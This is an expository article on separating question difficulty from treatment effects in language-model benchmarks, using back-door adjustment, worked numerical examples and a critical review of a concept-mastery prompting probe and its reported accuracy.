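# Separating problem difficulty from treatment effects when measuring what a language model knows

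## When difficulty biases a comparison, and how back-door adjustment removes the bias

Researchers measure what a language model knows mostly by giving it a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and counting the correct answers. They often compare scores to learn whether a hint helps, whether long written reasoning works better than short, whether a larger model does better than a smaller one, or whether a model recalls facts more reliably if they appeared often in training. These are questions about cause and effect, and researchers can answer them by comparing scores only if the questions on both sides are similarly difficult. If the hint was given mostly with easy questions, the hinted answers will be correct more often even if the hint had no effect.

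Statisticians call this problem confounding, and medicine, economics and agriculture have long had methods for dealing with it. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that language model developers have made surprisingly little use of these methods, although they often have to learn from logged data rather than randomized experiments. When the confounder is question difficulty, the basic method can be done by hand, though its assumptions require more care than the arithmetic.

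### What a correct answer can show

A correct answer is fairly weak evidence that a model knows something, because the model may have worked the answer out, recalled the question from its training text, guessed among four options, or followed some cue in the wording. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) illustrates this problem with two invented rules for answering the same task. One rule recomputes the answer from the quantities it depends on, and the other copies a cue that happens to hold the right value. Both give the correct answer to the original task, so they get the same score. If an experimenter edits the task but leaves the cue alone, the recomputing rule gives the new correct answer and the copying rule fails.

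Truong and Koyejo (2025) describe the same concern in causal terms in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook. They treat "this model has better reasoning ability" as a claim about what causes the score. Training data and model design should affect the score through ability. If the training data included the benchmark's questions, the data also affect the score directly, through memory.

A claim about knowledge therefore requires showing both that the hint, longer reasoning or bigger model raised the score and that the rise reflects knowledge. Adjusting for difficulty helps only with the first. For example, a hint that contains the answer will raise accuracy, but the higher score isn't evidence that the model knows more.

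### Treatment, outcome and difficulty

Three quantities describe the problem. The treatment, T, is whatever the experimenter wants to compare, such as a prompt, a hint, a length of reasoning, a choice of model, or exposure to a fact in training. The outcome, Y, is whether an answer is correct. Difficulty, D, is the property of a question that lowers the chance of a correct answer. Difficulty is not directly observable, and estimating it brings other problems. One way to estimate it is item response theory, which uses statistical models to infer question difficulty and test-taker ability together from a table of answers. For now, suppose that every question has a reliable label, easy or hard.

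A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The graph for a biased comparison has three arrows:

- T → Y: the treatment may change whether the answer is correct.
- D → Y: harder questions get fewer correct answers.
- D → T: the difficulty of a question influences which treatment it gets.

Drawing an arrow in a causal diagram is a weak assumption, since it only allows for an influence of unknown strength. Leaving one out is a much stronger assumption because, as Pearl stresses in *Causal inference in statistics*, a missing arrow means that the influence is zero.

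The arrow from D to Y is partly true by definition, but there is also experimental evidence that identifiable features of a question affect its difficulty. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) tests hypotheses about what makes questions hard by rewriting questions accordingly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, edits meant to make questions harder lowered mean accuracy by 15.27 percentage points, and edits meant to make them easier raised it by 32.18. On a structured part of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the changes were −23.88 and +28.52. Of 17 models, 14 lost accuracy on the harder GSM8K questions and 16 gained accuracy on the easier ones. Properly estimating each new question's difficulty would have required thousands of models, so the researchers used accuracy as a proxy for difficulty, which makes the experiment somewhat circular as evidence about difficulty.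 It is still good evidence that deliberate changes to a question move accuracy in a predictable direction, because mere fragility to rewording would be unlikely to lower scores under one kind of edit and raise them under the other.

Whether difficulty biases a comparison depends on the arrow from D to T, which is present in some studies and absent in others.

### Conditioning on a treatment and setting it

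"Accuracy with the hint" can mean two things. The first is the share of correct answers among the questions that happened to get the hint. This is conditioning, written P(Y | T = t). The second is the share of questions the model would answer correctly if the experimenter added the hint to every question. This is an intervention, written P(Y | do(T = t)).

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, makes the difference exact by attaching an equation to each variable in the graph:

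D = f_D(U_D)

T = f_T(D, U_T)

Y = f_Y(T, D, U_Y)

Each U stands for everything else that affects its variable, and the three Us are independent of one another. The functions can have any form. To represent do(T = t), we replace the equation for T with T = t and leave the other two equations unchanged. Difficulty still affects correctness after this operation, but it no longer affects the treatment, so the arrow from D to T disappears. Conditioning keeps all three equations and selects the questions for which the original equation for T yielded t. If that equation contains D, the selected questions will not have the same mix of difficulty as the benchmark.

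### A benchmark of 1,000 questions

In a hypothetical benchmark of 500 easy and 500 hard questions, the treatment is using a certain mathematical concept in the solution. Using the concept raises accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 on easy questions and from 0.40 to 0.50 on hard ones. The model attempts each question once, either with or without the concept. We ignore random variation, so the counts match these rates exactly.

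Now suppose the model uses the concept on 400 of the easy questions and 100 of the hard ones, or instead on 100 of the easy questions and 400 of the hard ones. The effect of the concept is the same in both cases.

| | Used on 400 easy, 100 hard | Used on 100 easy, 400 hard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the concept | 380 + 50 = 430 of 500 (86%) | 95 + 200 = 295 of 500 (59%) |
| Correct without it | 90 + 160 = 250 of 500 (50%) | 360 + 40 = 400 of 500 (80%) |
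| Raw gap | +36 points | −21 points |
| Gap on easy questions | +5 points | +5 points |
| Gap on hard questions | +10 points | +10 points |
| Adjusted effect | +7.5 points | +7.5 points |

In one case, the raw gap makes the concept look almost five times as useful as it is, and in the other it makes the concept look harmful. The second case is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a treatment that helps within every group appears to hurt in the pooled data.

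Back-door adjustment, shown in the last row, compares questions of the same difficulty. It averages the gap among easy questions and the gap among hard questions, weighting each gap by how common that difficulty is in the whole benchmark. Half the questions are easy and half are hard, so the effect is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 points. This is the difference between the model's accuracy if it used the concept on every question, which would be 72.5%, and its accuracy if it used the concept on none, which would be 65%.

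It is also possible to calculate the bias directly. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) gives the formula for someone who regresses correctness on the use of a concept and ignores difficulty:

estimated effect = true effect + [Cov(T, D) / Var(T)] × (change in accuracy per unit of difficulty)

D is 0 for an easy question and 1 for a hard one. When the concept goes mostly to easy questions, the covariance of T and D is −0.15 and the variance of T is 0.25, so their ratio is −0.6. Accuracy is 0.50 lower on hard questions than on easy ones without the concept and 0.45 lower with it, an average drop of 0.475. The bias is therefore −0.6 × −0.475 = +0.285, or 28.5 points, which added to the effect of 7.5 points gives the 36 points in the table. When the concept goes mostly to hard questions, the ratio is +0.6, the bias is −28.5 points, and the result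 is −21 points. The bias is zero if difficulty does not affect accuracy, which never happens in practice, or if treatment and difficulty are uncorrelated.

### The back-door criterion

With three variables it is obvious what to adjust for. Real studies involve more: the subject of the question, its length, its age, the benchmark it came from. Pearl's back-door criterion is a rule for reading off the graph which sets of variables are enough. A path, in this context, is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path from T to Y is one that starts with an arrow into T, such as T ← D → Y. A set of variables Z satisfies the criterion if:

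1. no variable in Z is a descendant of T, meaning that the treatment affects none of them, directly or through other variables; and
2. Z blocks every path between T and Y that contains an arrow into T.

Adjusting for a variable blocks a path if the variable is a common cause on that path (T ← D → Y) or a link in a chain (A → B → C). A collider, which is a variable that two arrows on the path point into (A → B ← C), blocks the path without adjustment. Adjusting for the collider or one of its descendants opens the path.

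In the 1,000-question example D alone satisfies both clauses. The use of a concept does not change how hard the question was to begin with, and D blocks the only back-door path. Pearl's theorem then gives the effect of the intervention in terms of quantities that anyone can compute from the records:

P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ_d P(Y | T = t, D = d) P(D = d)

The sum runs over the levels of difficulty. To see why it works, write out the probability of a complete record, that is, a question of difficulty d that gets treatment t and has outcome y:

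P(d, t, y) = P(d) × P(t | d) × P(y | t, d)

The middle factor describes how questions came by their treatments. An intervention replaces that mechanism with a constant, so the middle factor drops out. The other two stay as they were, because setting the treatment changes neither the stock of questions nor the way the model responds to a given treatment at a given difficulty. Summing what remains over d gives the formula. Ordinary conditioning keeps the middle factor, and the result is

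P(Y | T = t) = Σ_d P(Y | T = t, D = d) P(D = d | T = t)

The two expressions differ only in their weights. Conditioning weights each level of difficulty by how common it is among the questions that got treatment t, whereas the intervention weights it by how common it is in the whole benchmark. In the example, the conditional weights for the concept are 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the treatment, and the correct weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its propensity, the probability that its question receives the treatment it got, gives the same result. But Pearl stresses that propensity methods are another way of estimating the same sum, so they can't remove the bias if the chosen variables fail the back-door criterion.

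If nobody recorded the difficulty of the questions, no calculation can recover the concept's effect. The data would then consist of 430 correct and 70 incorrect answers with the concept, and 250 of each without it. These counts fit the true explanation, in which the concept raises accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. They also fit an explanation in which the concept has no effect and the model correctly answers 98% of easy questions and 38% of hard ones, since using the concept on 400 easy and 100 hard questions would again produce 86% accuracy with it and 50% without it. A third possibility is that difficulty played no part in the choice to use the concept, and the concept raises accuracy by 36 points. Because all three effects are compatible with the same data, the effect is not identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not determine it uniquely.

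A larger benchmark would not remove this bias. In Pearl's example, farmers choose which plots to fumigate against eelworms, partly based on last year's infestation, so the comparison of fumigated with unfumigated plots is biased "regardless of sample size". Frauen and colleagues describe a similar problem in evaluating language models. If the only available scores come from an automated judge that favours long answers, collecting more scores gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Ten thousand questions, allocated as in the first column of the table, would still show a 36-point gap, but with a narrower margin of error.

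### When every question receives every treatment

Many benchmark comparisons do not have this problem, because the experimenter runs the whole benchmark under each condition. Suppose the model attempts all 1,000 questions with the concept and then all 1,000 again without it. It answers 725 correctly in one run and 650 in the other. The raw gap of 7.5 points equals the adjusted effect, so the experimenter does not need to know which questions were hard.

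Difficulty mattered as much in these runs as before, and about halved the model's accuracy on the hard questions. But it lowered both runs' scores equally, since both contained the same 500 hard questions. In a fully crossed benchmark like this one, difficulty lowers scores without confounding the comparison. It confounds only when it influences which treatment a question gets. Truong and Koyejo make a related point about their own graph of the testing process, in which the properties of questions affect only the score. Harder questions lower the score for a given level of ability "but do not confound it". Pointing out that some questions are harder than others is therefore not an objection to a benchmark result unless the critic can also explain how the harder questions ended up on one side of the comparison.

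Assigning treatments at random also removes the arrow from D to T, but it balances difficulty across the conditions only on average. If a lottery sends 500 of the 1,000 questions to each condition, chance differences in the mix of easy and hard questions will typically shift the gap by about 1.5 points (one standard deviation), which is a fifth of a 7.5-point effect. Adjusting for difficulty is therefore still useful, even though there is no bias to remove. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) classifies a variable that affects only the outcome as neutral with respect to bias and possibly helpful for precision.

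The result of a crossed design also depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. The 7.5-point effect is an equally weighted average of 5 points on easy questions and 10 on hard ones. On a benchmark with 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, the same concept would have an effect of 6 points, and both figures would be correct for the questions used to calculate them.

In practice, the table of answers is often incomplete. Truong and Koyejo cite LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 programming questions with results for 72 models. Only 88.8% of the table has entries, because older models were tested on earlier editions with 713 or 880 questions. If the later questions are harder, the older models took an easier test, and difficulty biases the comparison in their favor. Adaptive tests deliberately give models different questions. They pick questions close to each model's estimated ability,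 so a strong model gets harder questions than a weak one, and raw accuracy understates the difference between them. For other treatments, a crossed design is impossible. For example, a given model's training data either included a fact or did not, so the same model cannot be tested under both conditions.

### Three assumptions

If the experimenter has not crossed or randomized the treatments, the adjustment formula yields a causal effect only under three assumptions: the treatment is well defined (consistency), treatment and outcome have no unmeasured common cause (exchangeability), and every treatment occurs at every level of difficulty (positivity). The UC Davis course notes *Observational Studies* list the same conditions.

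The treatment is well defined if T = t describes one thing, or several things that all have the same effect. Prompts rarely meet this standard without effort. A solution can "use a concept" because the prompt named it, because the prompt explained it over two paragraphs, or because the model brought it up unasked, and there is no reason to expect each of these to have the same 7.5-point effect. Even a one-word edit changes more than the experimenter intended. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased a sentence of the question instead, the model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the gender-swap result alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender. They also re-examined an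 earlier finding that models react to patients' demographics and writing style. With paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The same method still detected a clear gender bias when models had to infer occupations from short biographies.

Crossing the benchmark does not prevent this problem. Every question in the gender experiment appeared in both versions, so difficulty could not have confounded the result, but the obvious interpretation was still unwarranted. To measure the effect of a hint's content, an experimenter needs a comparison prompt of similar length without that content.

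Back-door adjustment depends mainly on the assumption that the treatment and the outcome have no unmeasured common cause. *Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines* (2024) states this formally as Y₀, Y₁ ⊥ T | D (in the notation used here), where Y₀ and Y₁ are the outcomes a question would have without and with the treatment. This means that, among questions of equal difficulty, those that got the treatment would have fared the same as the others under either condition. The assumption fails if the model uses the concept mainly on algebra questions and is also better at algebra than at other questions of the same difficulty. It also fails if the label "hard" covers a wide range of difficulty and the model used the concept mainly on the easier questions in that range. Neither failure would be visible in the recorded answers.

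*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) includes a comparison for which the researchers judged that the assumption did not hold. They tested language models in English on questions from MMLU-Pro and in Indian languages on questions from IndicMMLU-Pro. Under a neutral prompt, the models answered 62% of the English questions correctly and 48% of the Indic ones. The researchers do not attribute the 14-point gap to language, because the two benchmarks may also differ in subject matter, difficulty, the structure of the answer options and the process of translation. In the graph, the choice of benchmark determines both the language and these other features, and each feature opens a back-door path. The researchers also report comparisons within levels of difficulty, but these block only the path through difficulty. They cannot adjust for the benchmark itself, because each one covers only English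 or only Indian languages. They conclude that isolating the effect of language would require a matched set of translated questions, which amounts to a crossed design.

Finally, positivity requires that every treatment occur at every level of the confounder. Suppose the model used the concept on all 500 easy questions and on none of the hard ones. The formula needs the accuracy on hard questions with the concept and on easy questions without it, but the records contain neither. If those two rates could be anything from 0 to 1, the effect of the concept could lie anywhere between −22.5 and +77.5 points. A statistical model can fill the empty cells by extrapolation, but the answer then comes from its assumptions and not from the test. Nearly empty cells cause a milder version of this problem. If the concept appears in five solutions to hard questions, half of the adjusted estimate of accuracy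 with the concept rests on those five answers, and changing one of them moves the estimate by 10 points.

### What not to adjust for

The first clause of the back-door criterion forbids adjusting for anything the treatment changes, so it is not safe to adjust for every variable on record as a precaution. Suppose that a hint works entirely by getting the model to write a correct first step. If we compare only answers with a correct first step, hinted and unhinted answers will do equally well, and the hint will look useless because the adjustment has removed its effect. Cinelli and colleagues call this overcontrol bias, and they point out that adjusting for a consequence of the intermediate step also removes part of the effect. Many prompts change the length of the written reasoning, so adjusting for length can easily cause this bias.

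Filtering answers by correctness is a less obvious form of adjustment, and it can bias even a crossed benchmark. Suppose a researcher uses the two full runs of 1,000 questions to test whether the concept makes solutions longer, but looks only at correct ones. Without the concept, there are 450 correct answers to easy questions and 200 to hard ones. With it, there are 475 and 250. If solutions always take 200 words for easy questions and 600 for hard ones, with or without the concept, the average correct solution has 323 words without the concept and 338 with it. The concept appears to lengthen solutions by 15 words, but the difference arises only because hard questions make up a larger share of the correct answers when the concept is present.

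Pan and Pan measured this kind of distortion in research on whether a model's written reasoning drives its answer. Researchers test this by altering a step of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as it should. Some published analyses keep only the tasks that the model originally answered correctly. On 1,000 arithmetic tasks with the model GLM-5.3, this filter raised the measured rate of appropriate changes by 7.4 points over the rate for all tasks, and the gap was positive for all four models tested. The gap equals Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1), where A records an appropriate change and C a correct original answer, so it is zero only if A and C are uncorrelated. They tend to be correlated because easier tasks make both more likely. Pan and Pan used the number of arithmetic operations as a proxy for difficulty, and differences in that number accounted for 42.8% of the GLM-5.3 gap.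 They treat that share as descriptive, and the larger remaining part has no established explanation. To avoid the distortion, they propose scoring all the tasks whenever the correct response to the alteration is known for each one.

Adjusting for a variable can cause bias even when the treatment has no influence on that variable. Khamseh's Edinburgh lecture course, *Methods for Causal Inference*, includes the requirement that an adjustment create no new spurious paths. Suppose a benchmark's curators flag a question if it is unusually long or if its answer key is wrong, and long questions tend to get the hint. Length has no effect on correctness in this example, and the hint was given without regard to the answer keys, so the raw comparison is unbiased. Among the flagged questions, however, those that are not long must have a wrong key. They rarely got the hint, and the model is nearly always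 marked wrong on them, so the hint looks helpful. This bias arises because the flag is a collider, even though it was in place before anyone ran the model.

The difficulty label itself must not depend on the treatment. If a researcher calls a question hard because the model got it wrong in the runs being compared, the outcome affects the label, and so the treatment does too. In the extreme case, accuracy is 0% on every "hard" question and 100% on every "easy" one, with or without the hint, so no treatment could show an effect. To avoid this, *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* rates each question by how many models answer it correctly under a neutral prompt, excluding the model whose response is being explained.

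## Telling a model that it has mastered a concept

If an experimenter adds the same sentence to every prompt, a problem's difficulty can't influence the treatment. Tsuyoshi Okita does this in *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery*, which presents a system called CIKA (Causal Intervention for Knowledge Activation). The sentence is "Assume mastery of" followed by the name of a mathematical concept, such as inclusion–exclusion, a rule for counting the items in overlapping sets. If the model then answers correctly more often, Okita concludes that it already had the concept but had not been using it.

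*CORE* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that models can state a concept they fail to use. GPT-4o attempted exercises from an algebra textbook, and when asked to explain the concepts behind those it got wrong, it usually did so correctly. For example, it could state the rational root theorem, which limits the fractions that can solve a polynomial equation. But when a question swapped the numerator and the denominator, the model reasoned as if they were in the usual order.

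This was a qualitative check on failed exercises, so it doesn't show how common the gap is. Gao and colleagues also wrote 1,110 short quizzes on the textbook's concepts. Qwen2-Math-7B answered 74.3% of them correctly, but only 45.9% when it also had to answer three versions with reordered options correctly. The stricter rule would lower the score of any model that sometimes guesses. If the four answers were independent, a model that is right 74.3% of the time would get all four right 30.5% of the time.

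### The probe

Okita's probe measures the effect of one concept on one question:

probe = share of M attempts correct with "Assume mastery of c" − share correct without it

M is 10 in the experiments. If the model is right in 20% of ordinary attempts and in 5 of 10 attempts with the sentence, the probe gives +0.3. Okita takes a large positive value to mean that the model has the knowledge but did not activate it, a value near zero to mean that the model lacks the knowledge or the concept is irrelevant, and a negative value to mean that the model misapplies the concept.

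CIKA uses these estimates to search for correct answers. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, first answers a question by majority vote over eight attempts. If the vote is wrong, the model examines its failed answer and lists the concepts it may not have understood well. CIKA adds concepts from similar questions in a database of 244,530 entries and probes each candidate. It then runs a tree search, which tries sequences of concepts and favors those with large estimated effects. If that also fails, CIKA tries 12 general strategies, such as induction or proof by contradiction. The model's weights do not change throughout.

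### Difficulty within one question and across questions

Okita's case for intervening begins with the confounding described earlier, in which difficulty affects both whether a model uses a concept and whether its answer is correct. Adding the sentence regardless of difficulty makes the bias term zero, and accuracy with the sentence then equals the average that the back-door formula gives.

The argument is correct but unnecessary for the probe, which compares attempts at the same question. Difficulty is constant across those attempts, so the bias term is zero even without an intervention, and the sum in the adjustment formula has only one term. Difficulty could bias the estimate only if the probe compared different questions.

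Setting the concept by hand is still useful when comparing attempts at the same question. By chance, some attempts begin with a better reading of the question, which may make them more likely both to use the right concept and to reach the right answer. If we compared attempts that happened to use the concept with attempts that did not, we would credit the concept with the benefits of a better reading. Adding the sentence before the attempt begins avoids this error.

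Difficulty also confounds one of Okita's main supporting results. On 601 questions from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, Okita recorded the largest effect that any of CIKA's methods had on each question. This averaged 0.338 on the 108 questions CIKA solved and 0.055 on the 493 it did not, a ratio of 6.1, which Okita presents as evidence that the probe predicts success. But the model is rarely right on a very hard question under any prompt, so such a question tends both to have a small measured effect and to remain unsolved. Okita intervened on the prompts but not on the size of the effects, so this comparison is observational, with an open back-door path through difficulty. Correct answers under CIKA's prompts also contribute to both the measured effect and whether a question counts as solved. A fairer test would compare solved and unsolved questions of similar difficulty,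 using fresh attempts to measure the effect.

### Whether a prompt can set what a model knows

One objection is that a prompt only conditions the model on extra text, and so is not an intervention in Pearl's sense. Okita replies that whether it is an intervention depends on how the value of the treatment is set. The experimenter adds the sentence before the model has written anything, so neither the difficulty of the question nor the model's reasoning affects whether the sentence is there. Okita compares this to assigning patients to treatments in a randomized trial. On this argument, the prompt can count as an intervention without setting any internal state to "mastered".

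The reply is convincing as far as the sentence is concerned. The experimenter can estimate the effect of adding it without bias from difficulty. The effect of mastering the concept is a different quantity, however, and Okita does not claim that the two are equal. Instead, the report assumes that the answers under the prompt are close to those the model would give if its concept state really were set to "mastered". The distance between these two distributions of answers is at most δ, measured as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Because a correct answer is one such event, the two accuracies can differ by at most δ. This leads to the error bound:

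|estimated effect − true effect| ≤ sampling error of order 1/√M + δ

More attempts reduce the first term and leave the second unchanged. If we ignore sampling error, the order of two concepts is reliable only if their true effects differ by more than 2δ, since the two errors may go in opposite directions. The difficulty is that nobody can measure δ directly, because that would require a version of the model in which the concept had really been set to "mastered". Okita therefore gives three conditions, each of which would make δ small:

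1. **Modularity.** The model represents the concept locally, so the prompt activates only what relates to it.
2. **Independence.** The candidate concepts do not strongly influence one another, so setting one leaves the others as they were.
3. **Internalization.** The model learned the concept in training, so the prompt activates existing knowledge and does not supply new knowledge.

The third condition is plausible for common concepts, since the model's training included a lot of mathematics. Okita supports the first with research on how models store facts and represent truthfulness, but it is unknown whether a concept such as inclusion–exclusion is similarly localized. The second condition is the weakest, because the causal model behind CIKA allows concepts to depend on one another. Okita's example is that a model may need combinatorics before it can use inclusion–exclusion. A prompt that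 mentions one counting method will probably lead the model to use others too. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) describes the same problem in simulated experiments with people, where changing one variable in a prompt can alter others that the experimenter meant to hold constant. Specifying the other variables can help, but the model may then give them too much weight.

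The wording of the sentence is also a source of error. Yang and colleagues point out that a variable such as "mastery" can be worded in many ways, and that an experimenter can vary the wording to see whether the effect is stable. Okita used only one phrasing and proposes varying it in future work. Another proposed check is to tell the model that it has mastered all the candidate concepts at once. If the sentence is only a generic hint, this should help as much as naming the best concept.

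Studies of a similar prompt, which tells a model that it is an expert, suggest that telling a model it is competent does not dependably improve its answers. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told nine models "You are an expert in" a relevant field on 27 tasks, seven of them from the MATH collection of competition questions. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, accuracy rose or showed no significant change in 78% to 100% of the tasks. But irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found that expert personas do not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions and that experts from the wrong field sometimes reduce it. A 20-point gain from naming a specific concept would therefore be a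 notable exception.

### The test on 67 questions

Okita tested the probe on 67 of the harder questions in the MATH training set, chosen because the model answered them correctly 10% to 50% of the time without help. Each question had 3 to 15 candidate concepts, taken from similar questions and from written solutions. Okita probed every candidate with ten attempts and ranked the candidates by estimated effect. The control was a concept from an unrelated field, such as the angle bisector theorem for an algebra question.

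The top-ranked concept had an average effect of +0.219, compared with +0.039 for the unrelated concept. The difference of 0.181 (standard error 0.026) is statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁶). The top-ranked concept did better than the unrelated one on 52 of the 67 questions. Of all the candidate concepts, 42% had a positive effect. Okita takes this as a sign that the prompt works selectively, since a generic hint should help no matter which concept it names.

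The control uses the same sentence with a different concept, so it accounts for any general effect of telling the model that it has mastered something. But the comparison isn't fair, because Okita chose the top concept for having the largest of several estimates, while the control's estimate wasn't selected for its size.

### The largest of several noisy estimates

Ten attempts give a rough estimate of a model's accuracy. If the model is right 25% of the time, the share of correct answers in ten attempts has a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 10), or about 0.137. Some concepts will therefore seem to raise accuracy by 10 or 20 points by chance, and the concept whose score chance inflates most is likely to be ranked first.

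Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives its expected size when a researcher picks the best of K measured candidates:

overstatement due to selection = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, h² is the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and κ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of K candidates leads the average. If all the concepts are equally effective, h² is zero and the best candidate's lead is entirely due to chance. For eight candidates with normally distributed errors, κ is about 1.42, so the top estimate would exceed the truth by about 1.42 × 0.137 = 0.19.

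We can apply this more exactly to Okita's test, though this calculation is not in the report. The test covered 563 concept-question pairs, or about eight concepts per question. Suppose all eight have the same true effect as the unrelated control, and each of the ten attempts succeeds or fails independently. If the true accuracy with any of these prompts is 20%, the best of the eight concepts will score 38.9% on average, a lead of 0.19 over a typical single estimate. If it is 30%, the best will score 51.1%, a lead of 0.21. Both leads are slightly larger than the reported lead over the control, which was 0.181.

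The effect relative to unprompted attempts is similar. If the sentence has no effect, selection alone gives a top value of 0.19 at a base accuracy of 20% and 0.21 at 30%. If the sentence raises accuracy by the control's 0.039 whether or not the concept it names is relevant, the top value is between 0.24 and 0.26. The reported +0.219 lies between these two cases.

| | Okita's result | Expected if all concepts equal the control |
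|---|---|---|
| Lead of the top concept over the control | 0.181 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| Questions on which the top concept beats the control | 78% | about 82% |
| Average effect of the top concept | 0.219 | 0.24 to 0.26 |

The other evidence of selectivity is also close to what chance would produce. If no concept had any effect and we knew the base accuracy exactly, 32% of the estimates would be positive at a base accuracy of 20%, 47% at 25% and 35% at 30%. The reported share was 42%. With some concepts, every attempt failed on questions that the model sometimes answers correctly. Okita argues that a mere hint would not be expected to do this, but a model that is right 20% of the time will fail ten times in a row in 11% of cases. The most negative estimate, −0.5, is harder to explain by chance, since ten straight failures at a true accuracy of 50% happen only about once in a thousand probes,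 though one or two such results would not be surprising among hundreds of probes.

The calculation implies that the top concept should have a positive effect on about 95% of the questions, but the reported figure was 79%. One possible reason is error in the base accuracy. If Okita estimated it from only a few attempts, a lucky baseline would lower the estimates for all the concepts on that question. The number of concepts also varied, and some concepts may really have helped or harmed. The calculation shows that selection can account for a gap as large as the one observed, but not whether the concepts also had specific effects. The significance test can't settle this either, because it only tests whether the gap is larger than zero, and selection makes it larger than zero even if all the concepts are equal.

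The experimenter could settle the matter by rerunning each question with its top-ranked concept, discarding the attempts used to choose that concept, and comparing the new accuracy with that of the control. If the effect remained near +0.22, the probe would have found concepts that help, but if it fell to about +0.04, the original lead was luck. Ten new attempts on each of the 67 questions (670 in total) would be enough to determine the average, with a standard error of about 0.024 for the comparison. Alternatively, the experimenter could probe eight unrelated concepts per question and use the best of them as the control, so that selection raises both accuracies equally.

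Researchers who search for good prompts face the same problem. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends choosing a prompt on one set of labelled data and reporting its performance on another, because the highest-scoring prompt ranks first partly by chance. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests a more elaborate procedure that repeatedly splits the data and scores the selected prompt only on the held-out part. The procedure's error stayed between −0.09 and −0.03 percentage points at every budget tested.

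Finding which concept helps on a particular question takes many more attempts than estimating the average effect. Okita calculates that estimating the effects of five concepts to within 0.2, with 95% confidence for all of them together, requires 67 attempts per concept (coincidentally also the number of questions in the test). With ten attempts, the guaranteed margin is about 0.51, more than twice the average effect of the top concept. These guarantees are conservative because they hold for any base accuracy, but Okita accepts that ten attempts cannot rank concepts whose effects differ by a few points. CIKA applies a significance threshold before it treats a concept as causal. If it uses the ordinary standard error for ten attempts, an effect has to reach about 0.31 when accuracy with the prompt is near 45%, so a top concept with the average effect would not pass.

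Noisy rankings are less of a problem for CIKA as a search method. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes between estimating how good the selected treatment is and selecting a good one. An experimenter who only wants to select a good treatment loses nothing if the estimate is too high, as long as the best option is ranked first. A tree search can likewise benefit from rough guesses about which concepts to try. But a claim that the model had a concept and was not using it depends on the size of the effect, which selection distorts.

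### What an effect of zero means

A probe result near zero is common. On the 601 Omni-MATH questions, 71.5% showed no effect from any of CIKA's methods. Okita lists four possible readings of a zero:

- The model does not know the concept.
- The concept is irrelevant to the question.
- The model already uses the concept without being told, so the prompt cannot raise accuracy further.
- The concept helps only in combination with others.

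The probe cannot distinguish the first two, which have opposite implications for what the model knows. Counting every zero as a gap in its knowledge would therefore be a mistake.

The third reading follows from the choice of baseline. The probe compares the prompt with the model's ordinary behavior, in which it may already use the concept some of the time. Let u be the share of ordinary attempts that use it, and let a₁ and a₀ be the model's accuracy with and without it. If the prompt makes the model use the concept every time, with the same accuracy a₁, then

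probe = a₁ − [u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀] = (1 − u) × (a₁ − a₀)

If a concept raises accuracy by 40 points but the model already uses it in 90% of its attempts, the measured effect will be only 4 points, about the same as for the unrelated control. The probe can therefore detect less in models that are better at using what they know. Okita suggests estimating u by checking how often the concept appears in ordinary answers.

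In the fourth case, the model may need two concepts together to solve the question, with neither helping alone. CIKA's tree search can try combinations, but only of concepts already on the candidate list. Chance can also produce a measured effect of zero. If a concept raises accuracy from 20% to 30%, ten attempts will show no effect or a negative one 38% of the time.

Positive results need interpretation too, because some of the candidate concepts in the 67-question test came from written solutions, and naming one can tell the model which method to use. If the model then solves the question, it evidently knew enough to carry out the method, but it may not have been able to choose the method without help. This is still a useful finding, and it matches the kind of failure that Gao and colleagues observed. But it doesn't show that the model could already solve the question, because choosing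 the method is often the hard part.

### What an accuracy of 69.7% measures

CIKA's main result is a score of 69.7% on Omni-MATH-Rule, the 2,821 Omni-MATH questions whose answers a program can check. The initial vote solved 1,011 questions (35.8%), and the later stages solved 955 more (33.8%). Okita attributes these 955 solutions to knowledge that the model had but had not activated. On the full benchmark, CIKA scored 64.0%, compared with 60.5% for o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI.

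These figures are not comparable with ordinary accuracy. CIKA makes more than 110 calls to the model on each question that the initial vote gets wrong, and it checks its answers against the known solution as it goes. It stops after the vote if the vote is right, ends the tree search when it finds the correct answer, and accepts the first of the 12 general strategies that succeeds. The score is the share of questions on which some stage reached the right answer, while the figure for o1-mini comes from one attempt per question. Outside a benchmark there is no answer key, so the system would have to choose which of its answers to submit.

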